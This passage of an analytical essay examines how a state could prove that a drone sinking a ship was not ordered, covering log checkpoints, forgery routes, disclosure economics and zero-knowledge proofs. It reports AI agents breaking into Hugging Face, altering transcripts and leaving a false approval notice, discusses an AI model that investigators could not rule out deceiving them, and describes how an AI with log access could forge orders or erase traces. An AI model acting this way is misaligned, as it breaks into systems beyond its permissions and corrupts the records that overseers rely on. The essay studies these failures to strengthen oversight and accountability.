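Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks states' declarations of their nuclear material, and it distinguishes a correct declaration from a complete one. Its inspectors used to concentrate on declared sites. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared activities in 1991 exposed the weakness of this approach, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Iraq's declarations could all have been correct while a weapons programme continued at undeclared sites.

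The agency began to compare each state's declarations with everything else it could learn, including environmental samples, satellite images, imports and information from third parties, according to an article in its bulletin (IAEA, 2003). This still required a great deal of cooperation from the state. South Africa cooperated throughout a long and difficult check, which succeeded. North Korea cooperated well at first but much less as problems appeared, and in 2003 the agency still could not say whether the country's first declaration had been complete.

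B could compare A's log with physical evidence in the same way. If A had fitted the drones with anti-ship missiles for the first time just before the patrol, the log should contain the order and perhaps a reason. But the method works better for nuclear material than for orders. A secret weapons programme needs buildings, equipment and years of work, and it can leave traces in soil and water, whereas an officer can send an attack order in a few seconds.

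### How far a clean log should change B's mind

The philosopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains when failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, a bear has probably not visited, because a visiting bear would be likely to leave tracks. But if a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it is not evidence either way. Similarly, if an officer would send any attack order outside the log, a log with no order in it is not evidence that the officer gave none.

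The same reasoning gives a rough measure of what A's log is worth. Suppose that B starts at even odds that somebody ordered the attack. If nobody did, B expects a clean log 95% of the time, because even an innocent log might contain a carelessly worded order that seemed to permit the attack. "Clean" here means that the inspector has compared the log with any second record and found no order. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

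P(ordered | clean) = 0.5 × q / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.95)

Here q is the chance that an ordered attack would also leave a clean log. If q is 40%, the result is 0.20 / 0.675, or about 30%. The table also shows the results if B starts out 80% sure that A ordered the attack.

| Chance that an ordered attack leaves a clean log (q) | B's belief in an order, starting at 50% | B's belief in an order, starting at 80% |
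|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 30% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% |

When q is 95%, the log does not change B's estimate of the chance that A ordered the attack, however good its signatures are. B should assume a q this high if A's officers could easily have sent an order outside the log. When q is 5%, the log lowers even a suspicious B's estimate from 80% to 17%.

A second record is one way to reduce q. Suppose that A's commanders would keep an attack order out of the log 80% of the time. If B's interception or a neutral relay would catch half of these hidden orders, q is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To bring q down to 5%, the second record could miss only one hidden order in sixteen. That would be hard for intelligence services to achieve, but perhaps realistic for a relay that is the only way to reach the drones.

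All of these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often governments hide attack orders. B would also choose its own values, so A cannot settle the argument by presenting a calculation. A can still use the calculation to decide where to direct its effort. Once B has good checkpoints, sealing a maintenance port might reduce q considerably, while a stronger hash function would not change it.

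### The gate dilemma

An authorization gate should sharply reduce q, but a gate on the firing circuit should also have stopped the AI from attacking by itself. "The AI did it" may be a plausible explanation of the sinking if there was no gate, but it is hard to believe if the gate was very good. A better gate therefore gives B more reason to suspect that somebody in A found a way around it.

Suppose the gate wrongly lets through one in 1,000 of the AI's attempts to fire without an order, and an officer who tries to get around it succeeds one time in 100. Before the sinking, B thinks the AI and an officer are equally likely to make one such attempt. The drone then sinks the ship, and the log contains no order. An officer's attempt was ten times as likely to succeed, so B should now be about 91% sure that an officer was behind the attack. If A improves the gate so that it lets through only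 one in 10,000 of the AI's attempts, but does nothing to stop officers from getting around it, the figure rises to 99%.

A record of failed attempts could make A's account more credible. If the AI tried to fire 100 times without an order, the chance that at least one attempt would get through the original gate is about 9.5%. That is much higher than the officer's 1%, so B's belief in an order falls to roughly 10%. But if A's officers had seen the record and left the drones at sea, A would instead face a charge of knowingly tolerating the risk.

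Otherwise A has to show how the gate failed. One possible explanation is that A designed it to let some actions through without approval. In Shaw's system, an organisation chooses what happens when the component that grants permission does not answer. The system can either refuse the action or allow it and record that nobody approved it. By default, it allows the action. When Shaw tested the system with three kinds of failure, actions under the stricter setting went ahead only after a recorded approval.

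A navy might well prefer the looser setting, so that jamming could not disarm its drones mid-fight. Suppose jamming cut off drone 2 at 08:49, the gate then stopped requiring orders, and the AI sank the ship a minute later. A's log would contain a marker for the unapproved shot. If B had been jamming the strait, its own records would confirm part of A's account. But A would still have to admit that somebody had approved a setting that let the drones fire without orders whenever they lost contact. B could reasonably call that decision a standing authorization.

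A would have a better explanation if B's inspectors could reproduce a genuine fault on a surviving drone. They would also want to know when the fault had entered the software. A could have planted it the week before the attack, or its officers could have discovered an old fault and used it. If A had lodged a hash of the faulty version with witnesses a year earlier, B would at least know that nobody had added the fault for this attack. A would probably be reluctant to demonstrate the fault, because B would learn how to get past the gates on every other drone with the same software. A could repair those drones first, as long as it left at least one surviving drone from the patrol untouched for the inspectors.

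## How an authorization record could be forged

Even if B's inspectors reproduce a fault on a surviving drone, they will wonder whether A forged other parts of the record. A has the best opportunity to forge its own log, and a strong motive if somebody did order the sinking. A third country that hoped for a war between A and B could also steal a commander's key and insert an attack order, so that A's honest denial looked like a lie. The drones' AI could alter the log too if it had access.

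| Forger and method | What the forger needs | Main safeguard | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewrites recent entries | Its own keys and a few minutes | Frequent checkpoints | Changes since the last checkpoint |
| A keeps two logs | Three corrupt witnesses out of seven | Witnesses that A cannot influence, including B | Two logs, if A corrupts enough witnesses |
| A forces people to sign | Power over the key holders | Witnesses outside A's reach | False entries that are new when A lodges them |
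| A builds a flaw into the hardware | Control of design, production or repair | Inspectors who open randomly chosen parts | A flaw that the sample misses |
| A stages a malfunction | Planning before the attack | B's own records, and replays of the AI's behaviour | A real fault that A planted |
| An outsider or insider steals a key | The key and a way to submit orders | Two keys for every attack order | An attack on a false order, if the thief gets both keys |
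| The AI alters the log | Access to the keys or the logging software | Separate hardware for both | Mistakes in the separation |

### Rewriting the last few minutes

Suppose A's officers send drone 2 an attack order at 08:46, their equipment logs it automatically, and the drone sinks the ship at 08:50. If A lodges a checkpoint every hour, the latest is from 08:00 and the next is due at 09:00. A has 14 minutes after sending the order to delete the log entry, recalculate the tree and sign the result, and no witness will notice.

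If checkpoints were made every minute instead of every hour, A could rewrite at most a minute of entries rather than up to an hour. The 08:47 checkpoint would then seal the order three minutes before the drone fired, so A would have to remove the order before knowing whether the attack had succeeded.

Frequent checkpoints need very little computing, but they reduce A's secrecy somewhat. If B is a witness, it would see from the entry counts, minute by minute, when A was sending orders, so A's admirals would probably want longer intervals between checkpoints or many dummy entries.

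Signed receipts offer another check. Beshane's software gives a signed receipt with the record's number to whoever submits a request, and the holder can later challenge the log's owner to produce that record. If drone 2 kept a receipt for the 08:46 order and B recovered the drone, B would have A's signed receipt for an order missing from A's log.

A could also restore a backup from before the order and continue the log from there. Beshane's software does not guard against this, but a witness would reject the restored log if it did not extend the last checkpoint. If the authorization gate required a witnessed checkpoint with every order, A could not erase an order between the time a drone acted on it and the time it was witnessed, because drone 2 would have ignored the 08:46 order until the witnesses had signed a checkpoint that included it.

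### Coerced signatures and rigged hardware

A government can order its own officers to sign a false entry, or threaten them until they do, so it does not have to steal their keys. The signature looks the same whether or not the officer was willing. Suppose that after the sinking, A's government forces the fleet commander to sign a ban on attacking ships, dated the previous evening, and tries to add it to the log. The signature is valid, but the midnight checkpoint exposes the forgery because a log with the new entry doesn't match the hash that the witnesses hold.

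By coercing its own officers, A therefore gains little power to change entries made before the latest checkpoint. It would gain much more by coercing witnesses. A company that acts as a witness may have offices in A, or staff with relatives there, so the countries where the key holders live matter as well as the number of witnesses.

Hardware gives A more ways to cheat, because A builds or at least maintains the drones. It could install a gate with a hidden second input that fires the weapon without a log entry, or a chip whose secret key it already knows.

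Inspectors could open some of the parts before the patrol. Suppose A delivers 25 sealed gates and has rigged one of them. The inspectors pick five at random to take apart and let A install the other 20. They have a one in five chance of finding the rigged gate, assuming they would recognise the flaw. Opening more gates improves the odds but destroys expensive equipment. A needs only one rigged drone to sink a ship, but if the inspectors also decide which gate goes into which drone, A can't be sure which drone will get the rigged one.

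### A staged malfunction

If A planned the attack well in advance, it could invent a history of blocked attempts to fire, which would make a later claim of a malfunction more believable. For two months, the log would show the gate on drone 2 blocking shots at patrol ships, although the AI had never tried to fire. A would lodge every checkpoint on time, and every hash would match, because a hash shows only that an entry has not changed since A wrote it.

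B can test such a history against facts that A doesn't control. If the log has drone 2 aiming at a patrol ship at 14:10 on 3 May, B can compare that entry with where its ships were at the time. Inspectors could also rerun the drone's AI model on the sensor data from the recorded incidents. If the AI doesn't try to fire in any replay, it probably didn't produce those entries.

To pass both tests, A would have to train the drones to occasionally attack patrol ships and then send them near real ones. The fault would be real, but A would have put it there, and the training files and software versions would contain evidence of that.

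A could also fake just one entry, such as one stating that a third country's jamming had cut off drone 2 at 08:49. B could not easily check that claim.

A false history of blocked shots would still expose A to the charge of knowingly tolerating the risk. A might forge one anyway if it expected B to respond less harshly to negligence than to a deliberate attack.

### Stolen keys and false orders

A thief with the fleet commander's key can sign an attack order that the commander never gave. If the thief only adds the order to the log after the sinking, drone 2's receiver will have no record of it, and B's inspector can discover the mismatch. If the order also reaches the drone, the drone may obey it. In that case someone other than A's government did order the attack, and A can deny only that the order came from its own chain of command. If the thief is one of A's officers, B may see little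 difference between the forged order and one from A's government.

A can make theft harder by requiring signatures from two officers who keep their keys in separate places. Each officer's staff should also compare the log with their own notes every day, so that they notice orders they didn't send.

Stolen keys also give a dishonest government an excuse. If B finds a valid attack order in the log, A can claim that a thief signed it. The claim is much more believable if A told the witnesses about the theft before the sinking than if A first mentioned it afterwards. A log therefore needs a procedure for cancelling keys and recording when each key was cancelled. Beshane leaves both the cancellation and the regular replacement of keys to future work.

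### If the AI can reach the log

An AI system with access to the keys or the logging software could delete traces of its own actions or add an order that no person gave. A false order would hurt A more than a deletion, because the log would then contradict A's true denial that it ordered the attack. The agent in the British hacking exercise did something similar on a small scale when it edited its earlier posts and left a false notice of approval.

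The remedy is to keep the keys and the log on hardware that the AI cannot write to, and to have a separate device record what the drone's receiver picks up. Engineers can still make mistakes when they separate these systems. An AI that exchanges messages with officers might also persuade one of them to sign something false.

### Weapons that report late

A drone cannot lodge checkpoints while it is out of contact. If B's jamming isolates drone 2 from 02:00 to 08:00 and the drone uploads its records afterwards, A could rewrite up to six hours of entries, even if A's control station lodges checkpoints every minute. For example, A's technicians might meet the drone at 07:00 and edit its memory before the upload.

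Witnesses can limit when the records could have been written. Shortly before the drone leaves, they give it a fresh random number to include in its next entry, so nobody could have written that entry before the number existed. The first checkpoint after the drone's return shows that the entries existed by then. For the time in between, B has to rely on the drone's own clock and hash chain. If the drone erases each key after using it, as in Schneier and Kelsey's design, and A never had a copy of the starting key, the technicians could not rewrite earlier entries.

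Late records are less of a concern if the drone has a gate that accepts only witnessed orders. The drone can't accept a new order while it is cut off, so any order it obeys during those six hours was logged before it lost contact. The late records then mostly cover what the drone did. An emergency override would remove this protection, because A could use it during the blackout and edit the record before the upload.

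### How signatures age

A signature that nobody can forge on the day of the sinking may become easy to forge before a court examines it. Many signatures use RSA, whose public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who finds those primes can calculate the secret key used to sign. Finding them is easy for 3,233, which is 53 × 61, but the work grows very rapidly as the number gets longer.

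On 19 September 2026, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of an 896-bit (270-digit) number from a long-standing public challenge. Weis had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 processor-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The previous record, for an 862-bit number, was 16 days old, and the one before that dated from February 2020.

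Few navies are likely to sign orders with 896-bit keys, but longer keys may eventually be factored too. In 1999 the Netscape browser trusted a 512-bit key belonging to E-Certify, a Canadian company that vouched for the identity of websites. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring that key on a desktop computer, which was enough to reconstruct the secret key. If A's commander had signed orders with it in 1999, a hobbyist could now forge an order with a valid signature.

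A forger may not need to factor an RSA key to forge its signatures. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key with 1,380 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Factoring the key would take at least 500,000 core-years. The method works only on a type of RSA in which the signer doesn't see the message, and an order log would have no reason to use that type.

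RSA keys today usually have at least 2,048 bits. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that, with the best published method, factoring a number of that length would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. But somebody may have a better, unpublished method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet.

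The companies did not name the affected systems and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything based on RSA or elliptic curves, two common types of cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Beshane's receipts use an elliptic-curve signature, as do many other logs.

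The US National Security Agency responded on 2 December by telling operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The NSA (2026) also warned that keys and signature checks built into hardware may be impossible to update after purchase. A's drones might serve for decades with the commanders' public keys fixed in their gates, and anyone who broke the signature scheme during that time could send the drones an attack order that the check would accept.

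The newer schemes may fail as well. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, in July 2026, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it from the American standards process. Anthropic later found a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the official signature standards. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, says in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. But the group expects the attack to improve, and it recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. A could follow this advice by signing every checkpoint with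 two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both.

Hashes that A lodged early can protect old entries even after the signatures fail. Suppose that in 2036 somebody works out the signing key that A's commander used in 2026. The forger writes "sink the patrol ship", dates it to the morning of the attack and adds a valid signature. But the witnesses have held the top hash for that morning for ten years, and adding the false order to the log would change that hash. The forger would need to find a different log with the same hash, and breaking the signature scheme does not help with that.

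The same hash would stop A from disowning a real order. If the log contained an attack order, A might argue in 2036 that anybody could have forged the signature by then. The witnesses could show that the order and its signature already existed in 2026, when, as far as anyone knew, nobody could forge them.

This works only if the witnesses keep the hashes themselves. If A keeps only a time stamp, the stamp is no stronger than the signature of the body that issued it. Before that signature scheme fails, A can renew the stamp by having an outside body stamp the log and the old stamp together under a newer scheme. None of this protects future orders, because someone who breaks a key that A still uses can sign a new order, and the next checkpoint will seal it like any other.

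### Forged records and incomplete ones

A log with no forged entries may still be incomplete, and B's inspector has to check for forgery and omission in different ways. A forged record contains something false, so it often contradicts other evidence, such as an older checkpoint or the real position of B's ship. If A has signed two checkpoints that cannot both be true, B can show them to other governments, and A will have trouble explaining them as an accident. An order given outside the log leaves no such contradiction in it.

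Good defences against forgery therefore give a dishonest commander a reason to leave the log alone. To rewrite the 08:46 order, the commander would have to alter it before the next checkpoint and hope that no receipt survives on the drone. It would be much easier to send the order over a private satellite link and let the log record an ordinary patrol.

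## Selective disclosure and what silence would mean

Suppose A's officers ordered only an ordinary patrol, and A's log accurately records this. A could show B the log, but its admirals would probably want to keep most of it secret. B would then have to decide what A's reluctance means, and A would need a way to show enough of the log without revealing all of it.

### What an innocent state would give away

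Even the eight orders from the morning of the sinking contain information that A's navy would rather keep from B. The signatures show which officers can command the drones, so B would know whom to try to cut off first in a war. The order "Move to east sector" shows where A keeps watch, and a few weeks of such orders would reveal which areas it leaves unwatched.

The grants are more sensitive. If a grant excludes vessels that broadcast a civilian identification signal, B's warships could start broadcasting it. A grant to attack particular radars would reveal which of B's radars A has found. The list of actions the authorization gate blocked might help B work out how to confuse the gate.

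Much of the log has nothing to do with B. The same drones may have spent the previous week following a third country's submarine, using position data from an ally that never agreed to its disclosure. A may also want to keep the log closed to hide its own negligence. Even if A did not order the attack, the log might contain an engineer's warning that nobody acted on.

AI companies give similar reasons for not publishing their records. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions.

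### Why silence can look like guilt

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers, who know how good their products are and can either prove it or say nothing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, showed that saying nothing may not help a seller with a bad product. Their argument assumes that buyers know the seller has the evidence, and that the seller cannot fake it and can show it at no cost.

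To apply this to A, suppose that its log is one of four kinds, which B considers equally likely. After reading the log, B would estimate the chance that somebody in A permitted the attack as follows:

- 10% if the log contains no permission to use weapons
- 40% if it contains a vaguely worded grant
- 70% if it contains a grant that seems to fit the ship
- 100% if it contains an order naming the ship

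If A stayed silent whatever its log contained, B's estimate would be the average for the four logs, 55%. If A had the cleanest log, it would do better to show it and lower the estimate to 10%. B knows this, so it would take silence to mean that A has one of the other three logs, which average 70%. A would then also rather show the log with the vague grant. The remaining two logs average 85%, so A would show the 70% log as well. A would stay silent only if its log contained an order naming the ship, so B could treat silence as a confession.

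Witnesses make the first two assumptions more realistic. They hold A's checkpoints, so A cannot claim that it never kept a log, or replace the log with a more favorable one. A state that joins such a scheme gives up some excuses before it knows whether it will need them. But the third assumption is plainly false for A, because opening the log would do it great harm.

### When the evidence may not exist

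Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) relaxed the first assumption. In Dye's model, a company's managers may or may not have received information, and managers who have none cannot prove it. Investors therefore cannot tell whether silent managers have bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can safely stay silent.

An innocent A might have no usable log because the recorder failed or because the drones were too old to have one. Suppose that B starts at even odds that somebody ordered the attack. An innocent A shows a usable log with probability s, and a guilty A always stays silent. Bayes' theorem then gives:

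P(ordered | silence) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s))

If s is 80%, the result is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. If s is 30%, it is 0.5 / 0.85, or about 59%. The table also shows the results if B starts out 80% sure that A ordered the attack.

| Chance that an innocent A shows a usable log (s) | B's belief in an order after silence, starting at 50% | B's belief in an order after silence, starting at 80% |
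|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% |
| 30% | 59% | 85% |
| 0% | 50% | 80% |

An innocent A might also have a log and refuse to show it. If A has a usable log 80% of the time but would withhold it in half of those cases to protect other secrets, s is only 40%, and silence raises B's belief from 50% to about 63%. Robert Verrecchia reached a similar conclusion about companies in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). When disclosure is costly, investors cannot be sure whether a silent company has bad news or just wants to avoid the cost.

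This gives a dishonest state a reason to keep unreliable recorders, because frequent equipment failures make an excuse for silence more believable. Witnesses can limit this advantage. If they have received a checkpoint every ten minutes for two years with only three gaps, A will find it hard to explain why the fourth gap came on the morning of the sinking.

The table also assumes that a guilty A never has a clean log to show, but A would have one if an officer sent the attack order outside the log. Suppose that s is 80% and that a guilty A can show a clean log 40% of the time. Silence then raises B's belief that A is guilty from 50% to 75% instead of 83%, and a clean log lowers it to 33% instead of zero.

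B can apply the same reasoning to a single blacked-out line, and suspect the worst about any gap that A could easily have filled. A can make its redactions look less suspicious by publishing rules for them before any incident. If A has always said it keeps submarine positions secret for a year, B learns little when A withholds one, but more when A withholds something the rules don't cover.

### Redacted entries

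A can black out part of an order without breaking the log's hashes if it prepared the log for this. When A writes an entry, its computer hashes the time, the drone, the action and the place separately, adding different random characters to each to prevent guessing. It then combines these hashes into the hash of the whole entry. A can later reveal the time, the drone and the word "move" in order 5, and supply only the hash of "to east sector". B can recalculate the entry's hash to check that A has not changed the parts it revealed.

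B still has to trust that the hidden words are harmless. A field called "conditions" might contain a wind speed limit or permission to sink anything in the way. If A promises to reveal the field later, for instance in a year, B can then use the hash to check that the words haven't changed.

If the tree is sorted, A can prove that an order is absent from it without showing B any orders to the other drones. B still has to trust the auditor who checked the whole tree, and trust that A entered every order.

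### Questions chosen by B

If A decides which orders to open, it will choose harmless ones. Letting B choose is fairer, but a random sample can easily miss an attack order. If the log contains 1,000 orders, only one of them an attack order, and B opens 50 at random, it has a 5% chance of finding that one. B would do better to ask for every order from the two hours before the sinking, or every order signed by an officer it has overheard discussing the ship.

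Such questions carry risks for both sides. If B asked about a particular officer, A would learn that somebody is listening to that officer, so B might add questions whose answers it doesn't need. A has to worry about what B can learn by combining the answers. If B could keep asking which half of the remaining map contained the drones' base, ten answers would be enough to find the right square out of 1,024 (2¹⁰).

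A would therefore want to limit the questions to particular drones and hours, and B would have to trust that the limits left out nothing important. They would do best to agree on the limits before any incident, when A doesn't yet know what it might want to hide. After the sinking, B should treat a refusal to answer a permitted question much as it would treat silence about the whole log.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

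A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, A could use one to prove, without disclosing any entries, that its log contains no order to attack the ship. The idea comes from mathematics, but physicists have adapted it to a similar problem in nuclear disarmament. Treaty inspectors need to know that an object awaiting dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner cannot let them see the design.

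Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) and explained it with marbles. Suppose the owner has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it.

1. The owner secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets.
2. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket.
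3. The inspector counts the marbles in each bucket and finds 100 in both.

If the owner is honest, the inspector finds 100 marbles in both buckets whatever number the owner started with, and so learns only that the cups match. A dishonest owner with 30 marbles in one cup and 20 in the other could put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other, but this works only if the inspector happens to pair the cups and buckets as the owner hopes. The owner would succeed half the time in one round, but only about once in 1,000 attempts if the inspector insisted on ten rounds.

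For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. The inspectors have one warhead that they accept as genuine and a second object to compare with it. They send neutrons through both, and detectors behind each object count how many get through at each point. These counts would reveal the design, so the owner loads the detectors beforehand with secret counts, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to about the same total. The inspectors decide which detectors go behind which object. If the objects match, the picture is blank except for random noise. If the owner has removed part of the second object, the difference shows up in the totals.

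Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016, using stand-ins for warheads. Their detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics, which either side might have rigged.

The comparison works only if the warhead that the inspectors accepted as genuine really is genuine. If the owner supplies two identical fakes, they will match. The inspectors might reduce this risk by choosing the first warhead at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence.

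With an order log, A and B could use a mathematical proof instead of neutrons. They would agree on a program that reads the whole log, calculates its top hash, and checks whether any order in force at 08:50 permitted an attack on a vessel at the ship's position. A would run the program in private and give B a short proof of the result. The proof would show that the program ran correctly on a log with the top hash that B already holds, and that it found no such order. Some cryptocurrencies already use proofs of this general kind to check transactions without revealing their details.

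The checkpoint now serves the same role as the warhead that the inspectors accepted as genuine. If A ordered the attack but never logged the order, the proof will be valid and B will still get the wrong answer. The program can also only check orders written in a form that it can compare. It could handle a grant with coordinates, times and a target code, but a person would have to interpret an order such as "keep the strait clear".

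### A neutral examiner

A neutral examiner could read the whole log in private and tell B only whether it contained an order to attack the ship. Unlike a program, an examiner can interpret vague language, interview officers and follow up an odd entry. But A has to trust the examiner to keep its secrets, and B has to trust the examiner's honesty and skill. B also has to trust the terms of the examination, because even an honest examiner will reach the wrong conclusion if A withholds the records that matter.

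In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the incident. OpenAI was both the subject of the examination and the source of nearly all the evidence, and A would be in the same position. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the examination and their limits in unusual detail.

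OpenAI set the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a break-in at OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions. One was which instructions the agents had received, which is close to what B wants to know about the drones.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators were allowed to describe these terms, and they state that they noted every other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

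### How the investigators found the gaps

The investigators originally expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected, and roughly 200 more when they asked for broader data. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, which let them test how complete the transcripts were.

They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages. It concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

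OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit, which brought their total to six days on site. It supplied 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board, so the investigators now had about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, they identified the likely author of 99. They estimated that the transcripts now covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and that most of the rest was missing because individual transcripts had gaps. They did not learn until this visit that agents had altered parts of some transcripts.

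Wijk and colleagues do not suggest that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead them. The company said it had searched for signs of the intrusion, which is a reasonable way to start. But the investigators might easily have published from that selection. They had asked for broader data on 3 August and offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because reconstructing the data would take much longer. It supplied the larger set only after the test had shown how much was missing.

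Checking A's log against B's own intercepts would be a stronger test than the one at OpenAI, where the company supplied both sets of records. A simple selection rule, such as disclosing every order to a drone within 50 kilometres of the ship, would also be easier to check than A's judgment of which orders were relevant.

### What still rested on OpenAI's word

The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so they had almost nothing to test for the first part of the period. On that date, OpenAI replaced the system the agents had been using to communicate and, by its own account, erased the messages on it. OpenAI assured the investigators that they were not missing any critical steps from before then and that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no signs of redaction.

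The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They found many errors in its work and could not rule out that it had deceived them.

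The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the examination, METR said a thorough investigation would need, among other things, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. METR thought this might take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators eventually received most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers at some length, but they did not get the model, and their scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

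### Criticism of the terms

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the work to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the records. The comparison is harsh, since OpenAI extended the visits and supplied far more data when the investigators found gaps, but it is fair about the choice of dates, which the investigators could not change.

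Other researchers also found evidence elsewhere, in nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, then wrote to OpenAI to ask whether the investigators had received unrestricted access to the prompt logs for the whole operation, and if not, why not. Prompt logs are the nearest equivalent of A's order log. Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, had asked OpenAI to release its logs and called its reply insufficient because it had not released them.

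Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. No court or agency could do the same for B by forcing A's navy to open its files. B could only try to get A to agree, before any incident, to allow an examination if one occurred. A might accept because it wanted the same right against B.

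Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They say METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They admit that these concerns affected their judgment when they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

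Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also points to a problem for A and B, because an examiner who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. A single examiner chosen by A would probably have the same reason, whereas one appointed jointly by A and B for a fixed term would have less to lose by annoying A.

### Letting readers see what is missing

An examiner that cannot publish the evidence can still say how much is missing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a 2025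 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions and commented on the company's choice of redactions.

B would benefit from a similar arrangement. If the examiner reported that A had redacted three orders to drone 2 and that the conclusion depended on one of them, B would know what made the conclusion uncertain. It could then ask to see that order, perhaps in a private meeting.

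B also needs to know if A stops cooperating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint exercise with several AI companies, calls for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. According to a reader's comment on the report, one of its footnotes acknowledges that companies could leave the process silently at any time. Outsiders cannot count a company's silence against it if they never learn that it left. If A could withdraw from an examination in the same way, B might wait months for a report without knowing that the examination had ended. The agreement should therefore require the examiner to announce a withdrawal the same day.

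## Whether a rival would accept the record, and what acceptance would change

Suppose an examiner appointed by both sides reports that A's log is genuine and contains no order to sink the ship. B might still think A is lying, because somebody could have given the order outside the log. Or B might believe A and sink one of A's ships anyway, to show that it won't tolerate such accidents. The record therefore does little for A unless B checks it, believes A's account and responds differently.

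Cryptography and inspections mostly help B check the record. Whether B believes A depends on what A would have done if it had ordered the attack, and B's response depends on what B wants to achieve.

### Cheap talk

A statement is "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why a rival often learns nothing from such statements. In its model, one state announces what it would fight for, and its rival then decides how much to seize of whatever is in dispute. If a tough announcement led to a smaller seizure, a state that did not intend to fight would make one too. The rival knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

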